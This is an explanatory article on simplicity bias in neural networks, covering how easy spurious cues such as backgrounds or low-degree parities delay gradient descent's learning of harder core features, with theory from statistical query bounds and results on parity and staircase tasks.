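# How easy spurious cues delay the learning of harder core features

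## What are core features, spurious cues and the delay between them?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs match the labels on a set of examples. Often two different rules would match the labels about equally well. One rule is always right but hard to learn. The other is easy to learn, and some accident in how people collected the data makes it right most of the time. Networks usually learn the easy rule first. The delay is the extra time they then take to learn the hard rule, compared with how long they would have taken if the easy one had been useless.

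The usual example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. They put 95% of the waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards) in front of an ocean or a lake and 95% of the landbirds in front of a forest, then trained networks to tell the two kinds of bird apart. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. When they stopped training after a single pass through these images, a standard image network averaged 93.8% accuracy on new photographs, but only 6.7% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. After 300 passes, the average was 97.3% and the worst combination had risen to 60.0%. Roughly speaking, the network learned to use the background before it learned to recognize the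 bird.

Photographs are poorly suited to measuring how much later a network learns the core feature than the spurious cue. Nobody can say how much harder it is to recognise a gull than a forest, and the network had already trained on other photographs before the experiment began. Landbirds also outnumber waterbirds by about three to one, which by itself pushes a half-trained network towards answering "landbird". Over 300 passes through the training data, a network can also memorise the 56 waterbirds shown on land. This network classified every training image correctly, including those 56, but still misclassified four in ten new images from the group it did worst on.

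### The same problem in bits

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) replaces the photograph with a string of bits, each +1 or −1. In an example with 20 bits, the label is the product of ten of them, and the network has to find out which ten. The product of four other bits agrees with the label on 90% of the training examples, and the remaining six bits are noise. A product of k hidden bits is called a parity of degree k. It equals +1 when an even number of the bits are −1, and −1 otherwise.

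A core feature is a function of the input that always gives the correct label, both in training and after deployment. The ten-bit parity and the bird in the photographs are core features. A spurious cue is an easier function of the input that agrees with the label on most training examples, but this agreement may not hold after deployment. The four-bit parity and the background in the photographs are spurious cues. Majority examples are the training examples on which the cue agrees with the label, and minority examples are those on which it disagrees.

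The agreement rate, λ, is the majority's share of the training examples. It ranges from 0.5, where the cue carries no information about the label, to 1, where the cue and the core feature are indistinguishable in the training data. Waterbirds has λ = 0.95. Some papers, including *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026), use λ for the minority's share instead, so that paper's λ = 0.1 is an agreement rate of 0.9. From here on, λ always means the agreement rate.

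To produce data with a given λ, Qiu and colleagues draw each example with probability λ from the strings on which the two parities agree, and otherwise from the strings on which they disagree. At λ = 0.9, this is equivalent to drawing 20% of the examples uniformly from all strings and 80% from the agreeing ones. Each bit on its own is still equally likely to take either value, and both labels are equally common, so the data don't have the three-to-one imbalance of the photographs.

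Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, finds no consensus in the literature on what makes one feature "easier" than another. Some researchers count the straight pieces in a feature's decision boundary, some look at its frequency, some at the number of parameters a model needs to learn it, and others at the length of the shortest program that computes it. Qiu and colleagues call one feature easier than another if gradient descent learns it faster. This definition would be circular if the only evidence were that the network learned the cue first. Training on each feature separately before combining them avoids this problem. For parities, the one with the lower degree is easier, since gradient descent needs far longer to learn a parity of ten bits than one of four.

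*Position* (2026), a paper arguing for the study of training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks favour patterns because they are frequent, not because they are easy, and that simple patterns happen to be frequent. The bit strings don't rule this out, because any particular setting of four bits appears in one string out of 16, and any particular setting of ten bits in one out of 1,024.

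### The network and its training

Most of the theory concerns a two-layer network, with output

h(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x).

Each hidden neuron i multiplies every input bit by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The last layer multiplies each neuron's output by a weight aᵢ and adds the products to get h(x). The sign of h(x) is the predicted label and its size is the network's confidence. Qiu and colleagues use 100 hidden neurons.

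The margin is the network's output multiplied by the true label, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. An output of +3 has margin 3 if the label is +1, and margin −3 if the label is −1. Logistic loss turns the margin into a penalty, log(1 + e^(−margin)). The penalty is large for a confident mistake (3.05 at margin −3), 0.69 at margin 0, and small for a confident correct prediction (0.05 at margin 3). Once a prediction is correct, slightly more confidence reduces the penalty very little.

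Gradient descent computes, for a small batch of examples, how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the version most relevant here, each batch is a fresh sample from the distribution. Qiu and colleagues draw 64 strings at a time and call 10,000 strings an epoch. Because the samples are fresh, the network can't memorise a fixed list of exceptions, as it could with the bird photographs. A network that gets the minority examples right while keeping the majority examples right must therefore have learned something about the core feature.

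### Parities and staircases on three bits

Three bits are enough to show why a parity is an awkward thing to learn, and how a staircase function differs. A staircase function is a sum such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, in which each term adds one new bit to the last. To get a label out of it, Qiu and colleagues take +1 when the sum is zero or more and −1 when it is negative. These are all eight inputs:

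| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁x₂ | Parity x₁x₂x₃ | Staircase sum | Staircase label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

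Suppose a learner has discovered only that x₁ matters. Guessing x₁ gives the right staircase label in six of the eight rows, but the right parity in only four, which is chance. Adding x₂ doesn't help with the parity. For example, in the two rows where x₁ and x₂ are both +1, the parity is +1 once and −1 once. No smaller subset of its bits gives any information about a parity.

Fourier coefficients measure this. A function's Fourier coefficient on a set of bits is its correlation with the parity of those bits, which is the average of their product over all inputs. For the staircase label and x₁, the product is +1 in six rows and −1 in two, so the coefficient is (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.5 for x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₃, −0.5 for x₁x₃, and 0 for the other four subsets. The −0.5 is a by-product of cutting the staircase sum off at zero. The parity x₁x₂x₃ has a coefficient of 1 on all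 three bits together and 0 on every other subset.

So a network can lower its loss by learning part of a staircase, but not by learning part of a parity. Networks learn a staircase term by term, and the resulting steps in the training curve gave the function its name. A parity's training curve typically shows a long plateau, where the loss hardly changes, followed by a sudden drop. Qiu and colleagues think staircases are the better stand-in for real data because staircase loss curves look more like those of real tasks.

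When the task includes a cue, the label's correlation with any given parity over the training data equals the core feature's Fourier coefficient on that parity plus (2λ − 1) times the cue's. The 20-bit task has about a million possible parities, and at λ = 0.9 exactly two of them correlate with the label: the ten-bit core parity, at 1, and the four-bit cue, at 0.8. A learner that could check every parity would choose the core feature, but gradient descent does not check them one by one.

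### What ordinary accuracy hides

At λ = 0.9, a network that uses only the cue gets every majority example right and every minority example wrong. Its overall accuracy of 90% looks respectable, even though it has learned nothing about the core feature. If it improves enough to get half the minority examples right, overall accuracy rises from 90% to 95%. At λ = 0.99, the same improvement raises it from 99% to 99.5%, which is easy to mistake for noise.

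Core correlation measures how closely a network follows the core feature when the cue can't help it. It is the average of the core feature multiplied by the network's predicted sign, taken over balanced data, where the cue agrees with the label exactly half the time and so carries no information about it. A network that always follows the core feature scores 1. The cue-only network scores 0 because it is right half the time on balanced data, and the half-improved network from the last paragraph scores 0.5. Accuracy on balanced data is the core correlation plus 1, divided by 2, so a core correlation of 0.95 means 97.5% accuracy.

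Core correlation depends only on the network's output. The hidden layers may already represent the core feature while the last layer gives it too little weight to change the prediction. Decoded correlation tests for this by freezing the hidden layers, refitting the last layer on balanced data to predict a chosen feature, and scoring the result on further balanced examples. Qiu and colleagues do this separately for the core feature and the cue, using up to 2,000 examples for refitting and the same number for scoring.

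Practitioners use nearly the same step to repair a network. In last-layer retraining, they refit only the final layer, usually on data in which cue and label are uncorrelated, and keep the refitted network. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used it to inspect networks on several image and text tasks. They found that ordinary training produced features about as good as those from methods designed to resist spurious cues.

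A network can have a high decoded correlation without having learned the feature from the task at hand. Qiu and colleagues point out that networks pretrained on other images often have a very high decoded core correlation from the outset. On Waterbirds, then, much of the delay may be in starting to use the bird rather than in learning to recognise it. The Boolean networks start from random weights, so we have to measure whether their delay is in learning the core feature or in using it.

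### The delay, and two questions people mix up with it

Let T(λ) be the training time a network needs to reach a fixed core correlation, which Qiu and colleagues set at 0.95. The delay is T(λ) − T(0.5), the extra time compared with the same task at λ = 0.5, where the cue carries no information. Everything else must stay the same, including the length of the string, because a longer string would make the core parity harder to find even without a cue. The cue's bits therefore replace noise bits.

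This definition has limits. A run that doesn't reach 0.95 before training ends gives only a lower bound on the delay. On parity tasks, the delay also varies greatly between runs when the cue is both reliable and fairly complex, so an average over a few runs can mislead. On image data, core correlation may never reach the threshold. Qiu and colleagues saw it stay well below 0.9 in one task with pairs of stacked pictures. In such cases, one has to compare whole training curves instead of measuring the delay as a single number.

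The delay is only one of three things discussed under the name of simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to favour simple functions. The others are which feature is learned first and what remains of the cue afterwards. These can vary separately. A network might need a minute to learn the cue alone and an hour to learn the core feature alone. If the two didn't interact, a network trained on both would still learn the cue first, and it would learn the core feature after an hour, without delay. The order of learning is therefore no evidence of a delay. With staircases, the two features can grow side by side, in almost no order, and the core feature can still be late. A network whose predictions follow the core feature perfectly may also still represent the cue in its hidden layers, which core correlation doesn't measure.

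Researchers first studied the order in which networks learn features, and they saw it as a benefit. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) compared networks trained on real images with networks trained on noise, and concluded that networks learn simple patterns before they start to memorise. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) found that a simple linear classifier could account for most of a network's early performance. On one image task it explained 80% of the network's performance at the end of the early phase, against 31% for a random classifier of equal accuracy. The network also retained this linear part as training continued, which the paper offered as one reason why large networks generalise well. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly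 and colleagues, 2020) presented the same tendency as harmful. In one experiment, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 stacked on top of a photograph of a car or a truck, and either half was enough to predict the label perfectly. The trained networks relied on the digit alone, and scrambling the photographs left their outputs essentially unchanged. Because λ was 1, there were no minority examples that required the networks to use the photograph. The experiment could therefore show a core feature that is never learned, but it could not measure a delay. Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured how long the core feature took to learn while varying λ and the complexity of the cue separately.

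## Why are some features slower to learn by gradient descent?

In the 20-bit task, gradient descent learns the four-bit cue before the ten-bit core parity, even though the core parity correlates more strongly with the label. This is because gradient descent adjusts each weight according to an average over many examples, and such averages contain much less information about a ten-bit parity than about a four-bit one.

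### What averages reveal about a parity

Michael Kearns's *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (1998) introduced the standard model of learning from averages. The learning algorithm chooses a function of the input and the label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives only that function's average over the data, to within a tolerance τ, with no access to individual examples. Each such request is called a statistical query. For example, an algorithm could request the average of the label times x₁x₂. If the true average is 0.5 and τ is 0.1, the answer can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. Averages over a batch of B examples are typically off by about 1/√B, so the batches of 64 that Qiu and colleagues use correspond roughly to τ = 1/8.

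Parities are the classic hard case for such algorithms because any two different parities are uncorrelated. Suppose the label is x₁x₂x₃ and the algorithm tests the guess x₁x₂x₄. The shared bits cancel in the product of the two, leaving x₃x₄, which is +1 as often as −1. The guess therefore has zero correlation with the label, even though two of its three bits are right. A guess with every bit wrong also has zero correlation, so the algorithm can't tell from a wrong guess which bits to keep.

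A better-designed query can test several parities at once, but only a limited number. The squares of a query's correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation above τ. For all the others, zero is an acceptable answer, which doesn't distinguish between them. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives this argument for queries that multiply the label by a function of the input, and notes that the proof for general queries takes more work. There are roughly n^k ways to choose k bits out of n when k is small, so an algorithm that makes T queries needs T/τ² to be at least of order n^k (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*).

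There are 4,845 ways to choose four bits out of 20, and 184,756 ways to choose ten. At τ = 1/8, one query can test at most 64 of these candidates, so testing them all takes at least 76 queries for degree four and 2,887 for degree ten. Qiu and colleagues' network has 2,100 weights, and a single training step computes one average for each of them. At 20 bits, the bound would therefore allow training to finish in a couple of steps, far fewer than real training takes. But the bound rises steeply with string length. At 100 bits, a network with the same 100 neurons would need at least six steps for a parity of degree four and about 27 million for one of degree ten.

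A small number of random examples contains enough information to identify the right parity. Each one rules out about half of the wrong parities, so after 25 examples the expected number of wrong ten-bit parities that still fit every label is 0.006. In general, about k log n examples are enough, but an algorithm that works only with averages needs about n^k queries to find the right parity.

This result describes the class of parities as a whole. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) points out that such results guarantee only that some target is hard, and that gradient descent might still learn most targets quickly. For example, a network whose initial weights already favoured the right ten bits could learn that parity fast. But ordinary random initialization is symmetric across positions, so whichever ten-bit parity the experimenter chose is as hard to learn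 as the average for the class.

### The same limit for gradients

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, derived the limit directly for gradients. Fix the network's weights and compute the average gradient for every possible target. If the gradients are nearly the same whichever target is correct, following them can't lead to the right one. The paper proves that, for targets that are uncorrelated with each other, the variance of the gradient across targets is at most

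G² / (number of targets),

where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its weights. The result holds for any architecture and for the usual losses, so a deeper or wider network doesn't avoid it unless it also makes G enormous.

For the 20-bit task, the formula implies that the part of the gradient that depends on which bits are relevant is typically at most G/70 for degree four and G/430 for degree ten. At 100 bits, these limits fall to about G/2,000 and G/4,200,000.

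Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks on random parities that included each bit with probability one half. The networks had ten hidden neurons per input bit, more than enough to represent any parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as the input strings got longer, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than chance after a reasonable training time. A random parity on 30 bits depends on about 15 of them, so this is a harder test than the parities of degree two to four used in much of the later work.

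A second experiment showed the same difficulty with images. Each input was a set of k small pictures, each of a straight line, and the label was the product of k values, +1 for each line that sloped one way and −1 for each that sloped the other. One version of the network trained only on this product, while another also trained on the slope of each line. The version trained only on the product did worse as k grew, until it made no progress at all, even though it trained for 20,000 steps and the other for only 2,500. The slope of a line is easy to recognise, but the network had trouble learning it because the product gives almost no information about any single slope.

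### The signal one neuron receives

These bounds limit the signal but don't say what it consists of. Barak and colleagues worked it out for a single neuron of the max(0, w·x) type, with every weight initially set to 1. They used a simple loss, minus the label times the output. The gradient on weight i is then minus the average of

y · xᵢ · (1 if x₁ + … + xₙ ≥ 0, otherwise 0),

where y is the label. The last factor is there because the neuron outputs zero, and contributes no gradient, whenever its weighted sum is negative.

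Suppose the label y is x₁x₂x₃x₄. For the relevant bit x₁, the product y·x₁ is x₂x₃x₄, because x₁ times itself is always 1. For an irrelevant bit such as x₉, y·x₉ is x₁x₂x₃x₄x₉. The gradient on a relevant weight therefore measures how well a parity of three bits correlates with whether the neuron is active, while the gradient on an irrelevant weight measures this for a parity of five bits. If the label is a product of k bits, these parities have k − 1 and k + 1 bits.

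With all weights equal to 1, the neuron is active when at least half of the bits are +1, so its activity is a majority vote, rescaled from ±1 to 1 and 0. Up to sign, the gradient for each weight is half of a Fourier coefficient of the majority function. This coefficient is at level k − 1 for a relevant bit and level k + 1 for an irrelevant one, where the level is the number of bits in the corresponding parity. All coefficients at the same level are equal, because the majority function weights every bit equally. Barak and colleagues call the difference in size between the two levels the Fourier gap, and show that it is of order n^(−(k−1)/2). As long as there is a gap, an accurate enough estimate of the first gradient shows which bits are relevant.

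For an odd number of bits n and an odd level j, the size of the majority coefficient is exactly

C((n−1)/2, (j−1)/2) / C(n−1, j−1) × C(n−1, (n−1)/2) / 2^(n−1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. A majority vote among 20 bits can tie, so add one noise bit to the task to make n = 21. The second fraction is then 184,756/1,048,576, or 0.176. The first is 10/190 at level three and 210/125,970 at level nine. The leading coefficient is therefore about 0.0093 for a parity of degree four and 0.00029 for one of degree ten.

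This difference matters because of sampling noise. Each example contributes 1, −1 or 0 to the average, and about half contribute 0, so an average over B examples is typically off by 1/√(2B). The last column of the table gives the number of examples at which this error is as large as the gradient on a relevant weight.

| Degree of parity | Coefficient, relevant bit | Coefficient, irrelevant bit | Gradient on relevant weight | Examples until noise equals signal |
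| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.176 | 0.00927 | 0.0881 | 64 |
| 4 | 0.00927 | 0.00164 | 0.00464 | 23,000 |
| 6 | 0.00164 | 0.000546 | 0.000818 | 750,000 |
| 8 | 0.000546 | 0.000294 | 0.000273 | 6.7 million |
| 10 | 0.000294 | 0.000240 | 0.000147 | 23 million |

In a batch of 64, the noise is about 19 times the signal for degree four and 600 times for degree ten. At degree ten, it's also hard to tell relevant from irrelevant bits by the size of their gradients, because the coefficient for irrelevant bits is more than four fifths of the one for relevant bits, compared with less than a fifth at degree four.

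The table shows why a network learns the cue faster at first. At an agreement rate of 0.9, the cue's correlation with the label is 0.8 instead of 1, which reduces its gradient by a fifth. But its leading coefficient is 32 times that of the core feature, so the gradient on its bits is still about 25 times as large. The example counts don't predict training time, because they are for a single neuron with fixed weights. In a real network, 100 neurons start from different random weights, and the signal changes as the weights move.

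Majority's coefficient at level k is of order n^(−k/2). Qiu and colleagues give n^(−(k−1)/2), which is the order at level k − 1. That is the level that matters for a parity of degree k. This error doesn't affect their conclusion that the cue has the stronger initial gradient, because the ratio between two levels is the same under either formula.

At n = 21, the exact coefficient at level three is 32 times the one at level nine, whereas putting n = 21 into both formulas suggests a ratio of 21³, or about 9,300. The formulas describe how the coefficients scale as n grows while the degree stays fixed, and they leave out constants that depend heavily on the degree. The exact ratio rises to about 71,000 at 201 bits, so the advantage of a simple cue over a complex core feature depends on the length of the input as well as on the two degrees.

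### How long networks take

To test whether real networks come near the theoretical limit, Barak and colleagues trained 15 configurations on strings of n = 10, 20 and 30 bits, with parities of degree k = 2, 3 and 4. The configurations ranged from ordinary two-layer networks to single neurons with a sine wave in place of max(0, ·). The researchers also varied the loss, the distribution of the initial weights and the batch size, from 1 to 1,024. Every combination learned the parity perfectly within 100,000 steps, though the criterion was lenient because only at least 20% of 25 runs had to succeed at the best of four learning rates. The number of steps grew roughly as n^(O(k)), a power of n whose exponent is proportional to k. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16.

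A random search through the candidates would also take about n^k steps, but it would sometimes succeed almost immediately by luck. Barak and colleagues saw no such early successes in a million training runs. Runs from the same initial weights also took similar times, even when trained on different examples. Both results fit the account that a weak signal accumulates from the start, although the loss barely moves for most of that time.

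The tests don't establish how training time grows on larger problems, and the exponent got worse with longer strings. The tests also include parities of degree three, which the calculation for the all-ones neuron can't explain. Flipping every bit reverses a majority vote but leaves a parity of an even number of bits unchanged, so majority's coefficients at even levels are all zero. For a parity of odd degree k, levels k − 1 and k + 1 are both even, so the neuron gets no signal. The networks learned the degree-three parities anyway, so other initial weights must supply a signal that the calculation leaves out.

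The main theorem in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* covers only parities of even degree in a two-layer network whose initial weights are each +1 or −1. The first training step uses a batch of about n^k examples and replaces the initial first-layer weights with a multiple of the gradient, which is larger on the relevant bits. After that, only the last layer trains. The theorem also requires n to be at least of order k⁴, which means 10,000 bits or more for a parity of degree ten, so it doesn't apply to the 20-bit task. For an idealised network that multiplies k weighted sums, each over its own block of bits, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* proves that gradient descent works with any batch size, in roughly (n/k)^(2k−1) steps.

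Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, closed most of the gap to the lower bound with sign descent, which ignores gradients below a threshold and moves every other weight by the same fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss. Their neurons raise the weighted sum of the inputs to the power k instead of replacing negative sums with zero. The average gradient for the weight on an irrelevant bit is then exactly zero, because a kth power contains no product of k + 1 different bits.

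At every step, all the weights also shrink a little. In about half of the neurons, depending on the random initial signs, the gradient on the relevant weights exactly offsets this shrinkage, so those weights stay the same while the irrelevant ones shrink toward zero. In the other neurons, all the weights shrink toward zero. The resulting network computes the parity.

This takes about n^(k−1) examples, compared with n^(k+1) in the theorem of Barak and colleagues. Each example supplies one average for each of a neuron's n weights, so the total number of queries is about n^k, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The improvement depends on choosing an activation function to suit the degree of the parity, and Kou and colleagues acknowledge that extending the analysis to max(0, ·) is difficult. One earlier method in their comparison needs only about n examples, but it uses on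 the order of eⁿ neurons and eⁿ steps.

### Exceptions to the bounds

An algorithm that can use individual examples needs far fewer than n^k operations. If we write each +1 as 0 and each −1 as 1, a parity becomes the sum of the relevant bits modulo 2. Each example then gives a linear equation in n unknowns, where an unknown is 1 if its bit is relevant and 0 if not. For the 20-bit task, about 30 random examples almost always include 20 independent equations, and Gaussian elimination then finds the ten relevant bits almost instantly. A ten-bit parity is therefore hard to find from averages but not inherently complex.

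Gaussian elimination fails if even a few labels are wrong, because the equations then contradict each other. Researchers believe that any method needs n^(Ω(k)) steps to learn sparse parities from noisy labels, meaning the exponent is at least proportional to k. Some cryptographic schemes rely on closely related assumptions. Barak and colleagues found their networks could still learn when a constant fraction of the labels was wrong.

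Gradient descent can in principle access individual examples too, because the gradient for one example, computed precisely enough, may contain the whole example. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that whether training can do better than statistical queries depends on how precise the gradients are relative to the batch size. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) describes a network with specially designed initial weights that learns parities in polynomial time by stochastic gradient descent. Training this network amounts to running a different algorithm inside the training process, and random initialization would not produce such weights.

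Other exceptions concern correlational queries, a restricted kind of statistical query that returns only the average of the label times some function of the input. Training with squared error uses only these queries, since the other term in its gradient doesn't involve the label. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, proved a lower bound for correlational queries of order n to the power of the leap. The leap is the largest number of new bits that an algorithm must find at once, which is k for a parity and 1 for a staircase.

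*On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries* (Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro, 2024) shows that changing the loss can beat this bound. With absolute error instead of squared error, gradients are as powerful as general statistical queries. This helps greatly for some targets, because the learner can find the bits one at a time instead of nearly all at once. But it doesn't help with parities, because their labels are always +1 or −1. Any function of such a label is a constant plus a multiple of the label, so general queries reduce to correlational ones.

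Using the same batch twice can have a similar effect. After one step on a batch, the network's outputs on those examples already depend on their labels, so the next gradient can involve products of labels such as y², which correlational queries can't measure. This doesn't help with parities, because their y² is always 1. Repeated passes can still reduce the number of examples needed to learn a parity. Barak and colleagues found that networks with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, could memorise a training set of far fewer than n^k examples and later learn the parity from it.

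The order of the examples can matter even more. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) studies strings that form a random walk, each differing from the previous one in at most one bit. The parity's sign flips exactly when a relevant bit changes, so each change shows whether that bit is relevant. With a suitable loss, gradient descent can use these differences to find the relevant bits from a number of examples roughly proportional to n. The paper also proves that gradient descent with large batches, noisy gradients and standard losses doesn't get this benefit.

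None of these exceptions covers Qiu and colleagues' experiments with Boolean cues, where every string is fresh and independent of the others, labels have two values, and the initial weights are random. The lower bounds still don't strictly apply, because a statistical query allows the worst possible error within the tolerance, whereas errors in ordinary training come from random sampling. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) gives examples in which assuming worst-case error makes the predictions too pessimistic, and proves new bounds for ordinary stochastic gradient descent without that assumption.

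The argument depends on the size of the signal relative to the noise. If the average gradient is close to zero, the updates to a neuron's weights behave like an unbiased random walk. The weights grow, but they point towards the relevant inputs no more than a random direction would, with an alignment of about 1/√n. Two-layer networks in this situation provably can't learn certain periodic functions from any number of examples that is polynomial in n. These functions extend parities from bits to continuous inputs.

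## What happens when an easy cue is added to a hard Boolean task?

None of these bounds implies that an easy cue slows the learning of a hard feature. Qiu and colleagues tested whether it does by keeping the core feature fixed and varying only the cue's complexity or its agreement rate.

### How the data isolate the effect of the cue

In the 20-bit task, the cue and the core feature use separate bits. If the cue equals +1 on exactly half of all strings, as a parity does, then every pattern of the core bits is equally likely at any λ and always has the same label. Without the four cue bits, the training data at λ = 0.9 therefore have the same distribution as the data at λ = 0.5, and a majority example contains as much information about the core feature as a minority example. If the core feature takes longer to learn at λ = 0.9, the delay must come from the cue rather than from a shortage of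 evidence.

The main experiments use two pairs of features. In one pair, the cue is a parity of degree 4 and the core feature is a parity of degree 10. In the other, the cue is a staircase of degree 7 and the core feature is a staircase of degree 14. A staircase is much easier to learn than a parity of the same degree, because the training time grows polynomially with the degree instead of exponentially. A small flaw of the degree-14 staircase as a core feature is that about 60% of the labels are +1, because its sum has an even number of terms and can be zero, which counts as +1.

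Qiu and colleagues repeated the runs and measured the delay in epochs, each about 156 updates of the two-layer network. The default learning rate is 0.0001, and the momentum is 0.5, so half of each update carries over into the next. Networks with more layers behaved the same way.

### How long the core feature takes

The cue delayed learning of the core feature in both kinds of task, and simpler cues delayed it more. Even cues about as complex as the core feature, or slightly simpler, slowed learning substantially. Qiu and colleagues describe training time as a concave function of the cue's complexity. Taken literally, this means that making an easy cue somewhat harder shortens the delay only a little, and that most of the reduction comes as the cue approaches the core feature's complexity.

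The agreement rate had a less even effect. Training time hardly changed between λ = 0.5 and about λ = 0.8, where the cue is wrong on one example in five, but it rose steeply above that. A cue that is wrong on only one example in twenty therefore slows training a lot. With parities and λ above 0.9, core correlation also climbed much more slowly once it had started to rise, so the delay was not just a longer wait before a sudden jump.

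At λ = 0.9, the network eventually learned the core feature in both tasks. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, where λ was 1, the networks never used the harder feature.

The staircase results are more dependable than the parity results. Repeated staircase runs were similar to one another, while the parity runs varied more, and the difference between simple and complex cues was easier to see in the staircase runs.

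### Two phases with parities, one with staircases

With parities, the network's correlation with the cue rises quickly early in training. For a while, its predictions match the cue completely, while its correlation with the core feature stays close to zero. The network learns the core feature only later, in a separate phase.

Learning staircase functions involves no such division. The network fits the low-degree terms of both functions first, then the higher ones, so its correlations with the cue and the core feature rise together. A more reliable cue accounts for a larger share of the early learning, but the network is still learning the core feature at the same time.

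The Fourier coefficients may explain why. When a staircase sum is thresholded at zero, each of its terms has the same coefficient as a single vote in a majority of that size, which is 0.31 for the degree-7 cue and 0.21 for the degree-14 core feature. At λ = 0.9, the cue's coefficient shrinks by a fifth, so the cue's first bit has a correlation of 0.25 with the label, compared with 0.21 for the core feature's first bit. Gradient descent can therefore start learning both features at once. In the parity task, by contrast, the initial gradient on the cue's bits is about 25 times as large as on the core bits.

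Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the threshold near λ = 0.8: the cue's gradient exceeds the core feature's only when λ is high enough, and a very reliable cue is harder to unlearn. The same numbers fit the first reason well for staircases, where the cue's first bit overtakes the core feature's at λ = 0.84. They don't fit it for parities, where the four-bit cue already has the larger gradient at λ = 0.52. In the simplified model of training in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), early learning also depends on both how often the cue appears and how strong it is relative to the core feature. But for parities, something other than the initial gradients must explain why a cue at λ = 0.7 does so little damage.

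Whether learning happens in two phases also matters in practice, because a popular family of repair methods relies on it. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a first network briefly, treats the examples that network gets wrong as the minority, and gives them more weight when training a second network. This works if at some point the first network follows only the cue, because its mistakes are then exactly the minority examples.

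Qiu and colleagues measured how well such methods find the minority by dividing the number of examples in both the guessed and the true minority by the number in either. A perfect guess scores 1. Suppose 6,000 of 60,000 training examples are in the minority, and the first network misclassifies 4,500 of them along with 3,000 majority examples. The score is then 4,500/9,000, or 0.5. The methods identified the minority in the parity task. In a staircase task with a cue of degree 10 and a core feature of degree 14, the score never reached 0.5 during training. Retraining with the best guess left accuracy on the worst group at 42%, which is below chance.

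### From delay to lasting failure

All the timing results come from training on an unlimited supply of fresh strings. Qiu and colleagues also trained networks repeatedly on fixed sets of 20,000 to 60,000 strings, where the cue often harmed learning permanently. Many parity runs settled at a low core correlation, and which ones did depended heavily on the random starting weights. A network in the main experiments sees 20,000 strings in two epochs. That is also 800 times the 25 examples needed, in principle, to identify a ten-bit parity, so the training method caused the failure, not a lack of information in the data.

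The probable mechanism is memorisation. With fresh strings, a network that relies on the cue keeps making mistakes on new minority examples until it learns the core feature. With a fixed set, it can memorise the minority examples instead. At λ = 0.9, a set of 20,000 strings has only 2,000 minority examples, whereas a network without a useful cue would have to memorise all 20,000 labels. Once the network fits the minority examples confidently, they contribute almost nothing to the loss, so little pushes it towards the core feature. A longer delay gives the network more time to reach this point. Qiu and colleagues don't test this explanation, and conclude only that a cue raises the number of examples the network needs. But Sagawa and colleagues' network did show this pattern on Waterbirds.

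The final core correlations in two deliberately difficult tasks show how much is lost. The first is the staircase task with degrees 10 and 14, trained on 60,000 strings at λ = 0.9. The second, at λ = 0.95, uses images that each stack two photographs, with a truck or car as the cue and a cat or dog as the core feature.

| Task | Trained without a useful cue (λ = 0.5) | Trained with the cue | Trained with the cue, last layer refitted on balanced data |
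| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staircases | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Stacked photographs | 0.70 | 0.375 | 0.55 |

The cue reduced accuracy on balanced data from 88% to 78% for staircases and from 85% to 69% for photographs. Refitting the last layer recovered about half of the loss for photographs but less than a third for staircases. So in the staircase task, most of the damage is in the hidden layers, which represent the core feature less well than they would have without the cue.

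The staircase result also suggests that initial gradients don't fully explain the harm a cue does. For degrees 10 and 14 at λ = 0.9, the cue's first bit has a correlation of 0.18 with the label, slightly less than the 0.20 of the core feature's first bit, yet the cue still did considerable harm. The cue has fewer terms than the core feature, so the network can finish learning it sooner.

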